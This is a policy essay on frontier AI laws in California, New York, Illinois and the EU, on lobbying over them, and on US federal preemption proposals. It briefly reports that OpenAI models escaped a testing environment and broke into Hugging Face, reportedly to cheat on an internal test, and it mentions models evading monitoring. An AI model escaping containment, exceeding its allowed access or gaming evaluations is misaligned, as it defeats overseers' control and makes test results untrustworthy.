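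The trade groups' requests explain these changes less well than the coalition's letter explains those in California. Tech:NYC and CCIA urged Hochul to veto the bill, and the AI Alliance, which the Future of Life Institute lists among groups affiliated with Meta, objected to its scope and regulatory approach. These broad objections are not known to have included a request for the $500 million threshold or a different incident deadline. AI investors also funded a campaign against the bill's sponsor, Assembly member Alex Bores, but that does not show who suggested the amendments.

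Hochul's role is better documented. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she said she had agreed with legislators on several changes, including the wording of the 72-hour deadline. A company that spends two weeks deciding whether an event counts as an incident could still meet a deadline that starts when it decides, but would miss one that starts when it learns of the event.

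Much of the final RAISE Act's text came from California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. When New York copied California's definitions, it also adopted choices that California's legislators had made partly to satisfy the bill's opponents. A company could therefore benefit in New York from an argument it had won in Sacramento, even if it never raised that argument with Hochul.

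New York's RAISE Act still differs from California's SB 53. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, call the 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's 15 days. They also note that the new office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can make rules, a power California had taken from its attorney general before passing SB 53. According to Davis Polk, the office may also accept federal rules as an alternative for incident reporting, much as California's Office of Emergency Services may.

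The trade groups asked Hochul for a veto but instead got a law with lower penalties, fewer covered companies and no ban on releases. The revenue threshold did not exempt the largest developers, whose main gain was being able to use much of the same paperwork in both states.

### Illinois and the return of audits

Illinois's SB 315, taken up in 2026, drew heavily on two existing laws. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic openly endorsed the bill before it passed in May. The House approved it 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to MeriTalk.

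| Subject | Illinois law | Comparison with California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers above $500 million in annual revenue | Same revenue threshold |
| What large developers publish | Safety frameworks, from 2028 | Similar content, later start |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | Same as New York, shorter than California |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2028, with published results | Neither state requires them |
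| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | California's limit is $1 million |
| Whistleblowers | Legal protection and confidential reporting channels | Stronger rules on internal reporting |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the starting dates. Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*, a news aggregator's summary, gives the incident deadline and reports that trade groups warned about liability, unclear standards and the effect on open-source developers.

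OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill as a whole, so their endorsements do not show who wanted the audits. Either company could have accepted the audits to get a law that otherwise resembled those of the other two states. Supporting audits was also less risky than it may appear, because the auditor judges a developer largely by a plan that the developer wrote itself. A developer can reduce its chance of failing by promising less, though it must then publish the weaker promise.

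Illinois largely reversed the industry's gains on audits in California. California dropped a requirement for audits starting in 2030, but Illinois now requires the largest developers to hire auditors starting in 2028. Since a developer is likely to use similar safety plans in all three states, Californians can read about many of the same practices in the redacted Illinois audit reports. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three laws together to work as a national standard. State legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a developer would lose a lot of business by avoiding them.

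California and Illinois both gave the industry one form of protection by stopping local governments from adding their own rules. Two of the companies with the most at stake had endorsed the Illinois bill. When Governor Pritzker signed it, he said Congress and the president had not passed a similar law because many in Washington were "captive to special interests", according to Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.

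California has considered another way of using outside inspectors. In 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, under which the state would have approved private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but the original bill offered certified developers some protection from lawsuits. That protection would have given developers a reason to seek inspection, and also a reason to choose the most lenient inspector. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe California preparing in December 2026 to designate independent verifiers, which suggests that the state was still interested in the idea.

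### Compliance and enforcement by December 2026

Only California's law, SB 53, had taken effect by December 2026. New York's law and the first Illinois duties were due to take effect on 1 January 2027. No public enforcement action under SB 53 is known.

That is weak evidence that companies are complying. Incident reports and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so outsiders cannot check whether a developer sent one. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both summaries must be anonymous, so they may show how many reports arrived but not which companies sent them.

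SB 53's definitions determine whether OpenAI had to report an incident in July 2026. Two of its models escaped a secure testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an internal test. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes no injuries. The final version of SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, while the July 2025 version also included property damage. OpenAI might still have had to report the incident under the clause on deceptive models, depending on what the models did to avoid monitoring. It did disclose the incident publicly.

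In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to strengthen it. The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity standards. None of the 2025 versions had required that much, since they left developers to choose their own precautions.

OpenAI had learned from the break-in that a model can do damage before release, which is a good reason to change its position. It had also begun paying for these safeguards, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Competitors that did not have to pay for them would have an advantage. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could protect the public and also make it harder for smaller developers to compete. The burden on smaller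 developers would depend largely on whether California applied the new duties to companies below the $500 million revenue threshold.

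## Lobbying over the European Union's duties for general-purpose models

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, while American companies were contesting state bills that might never become law. Companies had lobbied over the Act's text since 2022. After it passed, they turned to the guidance explaining it, the technical standards behind it and the dates on which it would apply.

### What the AI Act requires of model providers

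The Act's duties apply to "providers", companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based. Every provider must document its model for authorities or for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

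The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", meaning a danger of large-scale harm. A company must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model. It must also assess and reduce the risks, which include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

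The Act does not set reporting deadlines in days, but the code of practice does, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Companies that wanted to influence what the law meant in practice therefore had good reason to lobby over the code.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now demand information, test models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

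### OpenAI and the high-risk category

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it planned to regulate AI mainly according to how it was used. Systems used in areas such as hiring or policing would count as "high-risk" and need human oversight and extensive records. Lawmakers later considered putting general-purpose systems in the same category, because customers could use them for almost anything.

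*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) used Commission documents to show how OpenAI opposed classifying general-purpose models as high-risk. Three employees raised the issue with officials in June 2022. In September the company sent a seven-page white paper arguing that GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, was not high-risk by itself. OpenAI asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have covered systems whose output could pass for human work. It also wanted to exempt minor uses, such as drafting job descriptions.

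The version of the AI Act the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment or treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Lawmakers had also added an exemption for systems that only assist human decisions. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, said of OpenAI, "They got what they asked for." OpenAI told Perrigo that it had commented at policymakers' request.

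The text closely matches OpenAI's requests, but Microsoft and Google also wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that put a model to a risky use. Axel Voss, a conservative member of the European Parliament, thought the high-risk label would catch many harmless activities. The white paper may have added little to what lawmakers were already hearing.

OpenAI did not escape regulation either. The Parliament created a separate category for foundation models, with lighter duties that included risk assessments, and OpenAI said it supported this. But in May 2023, the same month he asked the US Congress to license the most powerful systems, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the threat.

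### The push by France, Germany and Italy

The Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Commission and the national governments. Industry had far more access to senior Commission officials than anyone else. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, counts 97 meetings about AI with those officials in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies or trade associations and 12 were with civil society.

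Meeting counts don't show what anyone achieved. The group also obtained position papers that companies had sent to governments. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts and exempt models that were not on the market. Meta sent a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of provisions. In October, negotiators considered a top tier for the most capable models, which would require outside audits. Google asked them to reject this tier, comparing it to regulating how a car is built instead of crash-testing it.

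The American companies found allies among European governments that wanted their own AI industry. France had high hopes for Mistral AI, which had raised €105 million four weeks after its founding. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, wrote that the Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. He also helped organise a letter in which 150 European companies warned that heavy compliance costs would stifle innovation. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found that this argument was common in news coverage of AI policy. Germany had its own start-up to protect, Aleph Alpha, which had recently raised $500 million.

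In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and favoured self-regulation. The Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the three countries' position.

Corporate Europe Observatory treats the three governments' position as support for large American companies. This fairly describes the position's effect but does not establish the governments' motive. A government may back a domestic company to gain jobs or technological independence, without any American company persuading it. The episode also fits poorly with the theory that large firms seek regulation to keep out small ones. Cédric O said the rules would have kept European competitors from emerging, yet Google and Microsoft asked for lighter ones.

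The governments lost on the main point, because the final Act imposed binding duties on all providers, backed by fines. Microsoft did better on independent experts, since the Act lets companies test their own models. Negotiators also left much of the detail to a code of practice, which gave all sides another opportunity to argue for their positions.

### Access to the drafting of the code

The Commission appointed 13 experts to write the code, starting in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment on drafts, as Euronews (2025) reported. Other participants heavily outnumbered model developers, as Google complained, but the developers had better access.

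Corporate Europe Observatory worked with the German group LobbyControl to interview participants and collect lobbying papers for its report *Coded for Privileged Access*. They found that the experts held separate workshops for model providers, and that other participants never received the minutes. At ordinary meetings, those participants had to submit questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

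Meeting providers separately made practical sense because they would have to carry out the code and knew most about their own models. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society at all. But because the minutes were withheld, other participants could not answer what the companies had said. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, complained that a few leading American companies were again getting privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

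The two campaign groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One of these firms, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties could be politically troubling without amounting to a conflict of interest. The consultants reportedly summarised comments for the drafters, so they had some opportunity to affect the text, but the groups did not identify a passage the consultants had changed.

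### How the code changed

Companies had a strong bargaining position because the code was voluntary. If the largest developers refused to sign, the drafters would have wasted much of their work. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would take part. In confidential papers, Google and Microsoft argued that the second draft went beyond the Act and would hold back innovation.

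The US government joined the lobbying in April 2025, when its mission to the EU told the Commission that the code was too burdensome and pressed for a pause in implementing the Act. Fortune (2025) reported that European lawmakers who had helped write the Act had already warned against weakening it under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration.

The table compares the provisions that Corporate Europe Observatory tracked through the second and third drafts with the final code of July 2025.

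| Subject | Second draft | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A risk that providers of the most advanced models must assess | Optional, for consideration | Not among the four risks that providers must always assess, but they must consider threats to fundamental rights when looking for others |
| Copyright in datasets obtained from others | Due diligence | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information | No separate measure |
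| Copyright infringement by users or models | Ban on infringing uses | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output | Technical safeguards against infringing output, and terms of use that ban infringing uses |

The change on discrimination is the best-documented case of influence. Google and Microsoft argued in identical words, in papers to EU member states, that assessing this risk should be optional, and the third draft made it optional. The drafters may also have had a legal reason, because the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler systems can discriminate too. Both explanations could be true, since companies often succeed by giving officials an argument they can use.

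Companies kept one concession on copyright and partly lost another. The final code dropped the checks on other people's datasets, but its wording on infringing output is firmer than the third draft's. In April 2025 the campaign groups could compare only the second and third drafts, and that comparison makes the companies look more successful than they were.

The duties to assess risks and report serious incidents survived because the Act itself imposes them, and a code could only specify how to carry them out. Outside evaluation of some models also survived, though companies complained that it went beyond the Act, since negotiators had left mandatory outside testing out of the law in 2023.

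### Who signed

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two start-ups at the centre of the 2023 dispute.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It thereby accepted the code's most demanding duties on risk and declined the chapters on transparency and copyright. One participant told the campaign groups that industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright, and xAI's choice fits that account.

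Meta refused to sign any of the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Act begins as tech firms push back*. A company that does not sign is still bound by the Act and must show that it complies without using the most convenient method the Commission offers. Signing gives a company only partial protection. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that only official "harmonised standards" create a legal presumption of compliance. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

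If it does, companies will have another document to influence, and few nonprofits can spare the staff to do the same. A participant in European standard-setting told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies employ whole teams for this work, and that consultants who join the committees need not disclose their clients.

### Calls for delay and the digital omnibus

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked the Commission for a two-year pause in applying the Act. The duties for model providers took effect on schedule a month later. In November, however, the Commission proposed to postpone other parts of the law in a package of amendments called the digital omnibus.

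Companies lobbied hard over the EU's digital omnibus. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU digital omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* reproduces an account that Meta had met 38 times with members of parliamentary groups its authors class as far-right, compared with once in the previous term, and that the omnibus was a priority in those meetings. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compares the Commission's proposals, which also covered data protection, with the positions of technology companies.

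The part on AI became law on 27 July 2026. It delayed most high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies the delay on the grounds that standards and national authorities were not ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, so there was a case for delay whatever the companies wanted.

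The omnibus did not postpone or remove the duties of general-purpose model providers. It affects these companies through the products they build on their models. Providers of image generators, chatbots and similar systems already on the market got four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks to their systems' output. However, the unofficial guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes new AI Office powers that include daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

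Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act excessive and dismisses the changes as mostly cosmetic. She understates the value of a 16-month delay to companies that sell high-risk systems, but she is nearly right about model providers, which asked for a pause and did not get one, even with the US government's support.

Institutions partly explain the contrast with Washington. A new US president acting alone could end the federal reporting requirement, whereas the European companies needed a Commission proposal and the agreement of the Parliament and the national governments.

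### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office had taken no action against any company by late August 2026, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). It prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", private discussions about how a provider assesses and reduces risks, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains. If the dialogues fail, it can use its formal powers. These talks may correct problems faster than a lawsuit would, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company has improved its practices or persuaded the office to drop a demand.

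OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 raised doubts about how much the office was learning. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had found out about the break-in from a company blog post. The duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year by then, but the power to fine companies for ignoring it was still days away.

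The office also has few specialists and must compete with the companies to hire them. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* that the office plans to bring in outside scientists and safety firms. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the Parliament, told Bertuzzi he feared that Washington would treat enforcement as an attack on American business, as it had when the Commission tried to fine Google under a different law. A company facing a penalty under the AI Act could therefore ask the US government to intervene, whereas federal intervention against a fine from California would invite a dispute over states' rights.

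## Federal preemption: the argument that states should not make these rules

American companies that dislike a state's reporting law can ask Congress to preempt it. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can override a state's rules or bar states from regulating a subject entirely. Congress and the White House have tried to preempt state AI rules several times since 2025, and the later attempts offered much more federal regulation in return than the earlier ones.

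### Federal minimums and maximums

Some federal laws set a minimum that states may exceed. The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, for example, and many states require more. Others set a maximum, such as the law that bars states from imposing medical device safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones.

Congress can also bar state rules without replacing them with federal ones. In 1978, for example, it ended federal control of airline fares and stopped states from regulating them.

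Companies that want preemption usually ask for a "national standard" for AI. The phrase leaves unclear whether states could still require more, and whether companies would have any federal duties.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption complain most often about a "patchwork" in which a company might face different duties in every state. They argue that consistent national standards would reduce this fragmentation and help innovation, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, has pushed for federal rules on the same grounds.

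The argument has some merit for frontier models. A developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, so it cannot easily follow one set of rules in California and another in Texas. The strictest state may in practice set the rules for the whole country, even though people in other states cannot vote there. Perault and Ramaswamy made a version of this argument for Andreessen Horowitz.

Courts may reject this argument unless Congress passes a law overriding state rules. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though almost all the pork sold there came from other states. A company challenging a state AI law would probably have to show more than high costs in other states, for example that the law favours local businesses.

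OpenAI's argument that frontier AI is a matter of national security is a good reason for federal officials to test models, but a weaker one for stopping California from making a company publish its safety plan, because publishing the plan requires no classified knowledge.

The simplest reply to all these arguments is that Congress has not acted. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reviewed the federal proposals in mid-2026 and found many bills but little progress towards enacting them. Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law by early December. If the states had waited for one, no American law would require these companies to publish safety plans or report incidents.

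### How far the state laws conflict

A company can apparently obey the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois at the same time, so the laws do not conflict in the strict sense. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours of discovering it meets the deadline in all three states, and hiring an auditor to comply with Illinois law breaks no rule in the other two. The three laws also use the same compute and revenue thresholds, so one safety plan can probably satisfy all of them.

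State rules cause some duplication. A developer must send incident reports to more than one agency, and only California requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that New York and Illinois also require large developers to keep up-to-date filings on their ownership and business. These requirements add costs, mainly for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

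State requirements could diverge further, because New York's new office can write its own rules, which may differ from California's. Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that would assess AI developers under a government licence, and California is preparing to designate its own verifiers. If several states each required an auditor they had approved, a developer might have to pay for several inspections of the same model. Repeated inspections would be a much better argument for a national rule than the difference between reporting deadlines of 72 hours and 15 days.

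The complaint about a patchwork of state rules is also stronger for other AI laws than for the frontier laws. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and it applies to start-ups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies. But Congress could address objections to AB 2013 without cancelling the frontier laws too.

### The 2025 moratorium

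The first serious attempt at preemption was a ten-year moratorium that Republicans put in a 2025 budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, but not laws that made AI easier to deploy. It would have covered hiring software and chatbots as well as frontier models.

The moratorium included no federal duty to replace state rules. Google, Meta and OpenAI favoured preemption that year, and Anthropic opposed it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ten-year ban "too blunt" and urged Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose how they tested them and publish their plans for reducing risks.

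Negotiators shortened the moratorium to five years, but the compromise collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The vote exaggerates how unpopular preemption was, because Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once the compromise had failed. By November, Republicans were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

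### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the one he signed on 11 December 2025 relied on lawsuits and limits on federal funding. He directed the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over AI laws that the administration considered unconstitutional or otherwise unlawful, including laws it thought interfered with interstate commerce. He directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some federal broadband funding from states that had them. He also told other agencies to consider similar conditions for their own grants.

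The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. This was the only federal duty proposed, and the FCC was asked only to consider it. The FCC regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, so its authority over AI models would have been doubtful. Critics could have objected, as they did to Biden's reporting rule, that the standard stretched an old law.

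Trump's order also called for draft legislation to put to Congress, and the White House published its recommendations in March 2026, according to CSIS.

Meanwhile the administration directly opposed at least one state bill, a frontier AI law proposed by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah. The White House called the bill "unfixable" in a letter, and it died in the state Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. This does not prove that the letter caused the bill to fail. But when the administration opposed the bill, it had no federal rules to offer in its place.

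### The Great American AI Act

The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026, would have frozen state laws for three years but contained most of the duties in those laws.

Large developers would have had to publish and follow safety frameworks and report incidents to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Every six months, they would have had to hire a licensed IVO to check whether they were complying and whether their precautions were adequate. The Illinois audit covers only compliance. The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, which then had $15 million, according to Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The money made the offer more credible, because a federal rule does little if the agency in charge cannot afford the staff to enforce it.

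The draft was stricter than the state laws in some respects and looser in others. Developers would have had to report some dangerous incidents even if nobody was hurt, a requirement that California's legislators had largely removed from SB 53. But the draft did not count a model's attempts to deceive its developer as an incident, and it exempted companies with revenue of $50 million or less from even the lighter duties. It allowed fines of up to $1 million for each day a violation continued.

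States would have lost the power to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They could still have regulated how people used or sold AI, and general laws on matters such as civil rights, privacy and product liability would have stayed in force. But the boundary between regulating development and regulating use or sale is unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that if a state law on chatbots already on sale requires changes to the model's training, a court might decide that it regulates development.

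Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and preempt certain others, including AB 2013. Roll Call noted that the bill did not distinguish between the two groups. In either case, a state could no longer have enforced its own law, but its attorney general could have sued under the federal one. Trahan's office compared this arrangement to the Clean Air Act. The comparison is generous, because the Clean Air Act lets states set stricter limits for factories and power plants, and the draft would not have let them set stricter rules for developers.

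The draft satisfied few groups. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which supports AI safeguards, said the draft would turn the states' floor into "a federal ceiling". ARI had already been running advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, against a ban on state AI laws. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but said Congress should not pass it without narrowing the preemption and strengthening federal powers.

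The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry groups also opposed the draft. They evidently would not accept just any bill that overrode the states. But the draft ran to 269 pages and also required employers to give notice of layoffs caused by AI, so some groups may have objected to parts unrelated to frontier models.

### The first FRONTIER Act

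Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The June draft would have overridden every state rule on model development, but the new bill would have overridden only rules on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. California's law on training data would therefore probably have survived.

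The three state frontier laws were the main targets. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as examples of what the clause was aimed at, although it describes the clause as a ban on "new substantive obligations", which might seem to spare existing laws.

The bill divided companies that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations into three tiers.

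| Tier | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Report incidents; publish a report on each new model |
| Large | Annual revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Annual revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Continuous assessment by a licensed IVO |

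The states' revenue test leaves a gap for developers with large computing budgets and few customers. The FRONTIER Act's spending test would have narrowed that gap by placing such companies in the large tier once their revenue passed $50 million.

The bill was also stricter about incidents than the June draft, which had copied California's 15 days. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they knew enough to reasonably believe it had happened. A slow internal investigation could therefore not have postponed the deadline, although it can in New York. Reportable incidents included loss of control and theft of model weights, even if no one was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face that month. In Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan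 FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican cosponsor, mentioned a similar escape from a developer's testing environment and said that such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors".

The bill's limits on the government may have been its most attractive provision for companies. The commerce secretary could have suspended a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would have expired within 45 days and a final one after 90 days unless renewed. The secretary would have had to give reasons and defend them at a hearing if the company asked for one. No federal official could have used any other law to restrict a model on those grounds. If the bill had been in force in June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick would have had difficulty using export controls to restrict Anthropic's models if his reason was an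 imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill also let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, though only to focus the law on developers that pose catastrophic risks. An administration hostile to regulation could have used this power to exempt companies from the federal duties, and preemption would have stopped states from imposing their own.

*What They're Saying*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, quotes praise for the new bill from think tanks and AI safety groups, but none from an AI developer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere. The digital-rights group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases.

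Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) still objected to the preemption. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it also complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill let any member of the public report a safety incident confidentially, but an employee may know that a company is ignoring its own safety framework before any incident happens.

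### The Senate draft of September 2026

In the Senate, Cruz was negotiating a separate bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would have overridden state AI laws but imposed heavier federal duties than reporting. Developers would have had a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan reported that the government could have blocked the release of an unsafe model, and that the company could have challenged the decision in court.

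Cruz had moved a long way from supporting a moratorium on state laws with no federal duties. But the senators had not published a text by mid-September, and they still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Until the senators settled this, nobody could tell whether states would be giving up their laws for stronger federal rules.

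### Bills that leave stronger state laws standing

By early December, the main proposals in Congress no longer required states to give up their own rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have experts evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would set a federal minimum and leave stronger state laws in place.

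Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not a sponsor, though Trahan has said they are still talking. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors for the July version, and three of the bill's six backers were Republicans. Removing the preemption may have reduced Republican support for the bill, although Obernolte's absence does not prove this.

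Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a licensing law that would require developers of advanced models to get approval before releasing them, after an assessment by an independent verification organisation. The government was already approving some releases informally, so this would be a smaller change than it sounds. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes how OpenAI limited the launch of new models to selected partners at the government's request. In July the administration cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for general release. A licensing law would at least tell companies what they had to do to get approval.

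The SAFE AI Act draft, from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. They published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and a full draft about two weeks later. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against other people. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improved and require human oversight of AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated research. Most of these provisions would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem.

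Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which improves the prospects of bills without preemption. Trump could still veto them.

### Different rules or no rules

The table shows what each proposal would have taken from the states, what it offered in return, and companies' known positions.

| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Federal duties offered | Companies and trade associations |
|---|---|---|---|
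| Moratorium, 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing most AI laws, later cut to five | None | Google, Meta and OpenAI favoured preemption; Anthropic opposed it |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and loss of federal funds | A possible disclosure standard | No developer's position known |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Three-year freeze on laws about model development | Safety frameworks, incident reports and audits twice a year | Some industry groups opposed it |
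| First FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Ban on state rules in three areas | Similar duties, with emergency orders | No developer among the supporters whom Trahan's office quoted |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Override of state AI laws | Duty of care and power to block releases | No developer's position known |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, late 2026 | Stronger laws survive | Outside verification and power to block models | No developer's position known |
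| MONITOR Act, late 2026 | Stronger laws survive | Licensing | No developer's position known |
| SAFE AI Act draft, late 2026 | Stronger laws survive | Government testing and binding standards | No developer's position known |

Companies supported preemption most clearly in the year when Congress was offering it with no duties attached. A company that backed the moratorium was asking for no rules, at least until Congress wrote some. It may have sincerely expected Congress to do so, but the moratorium did not require it.

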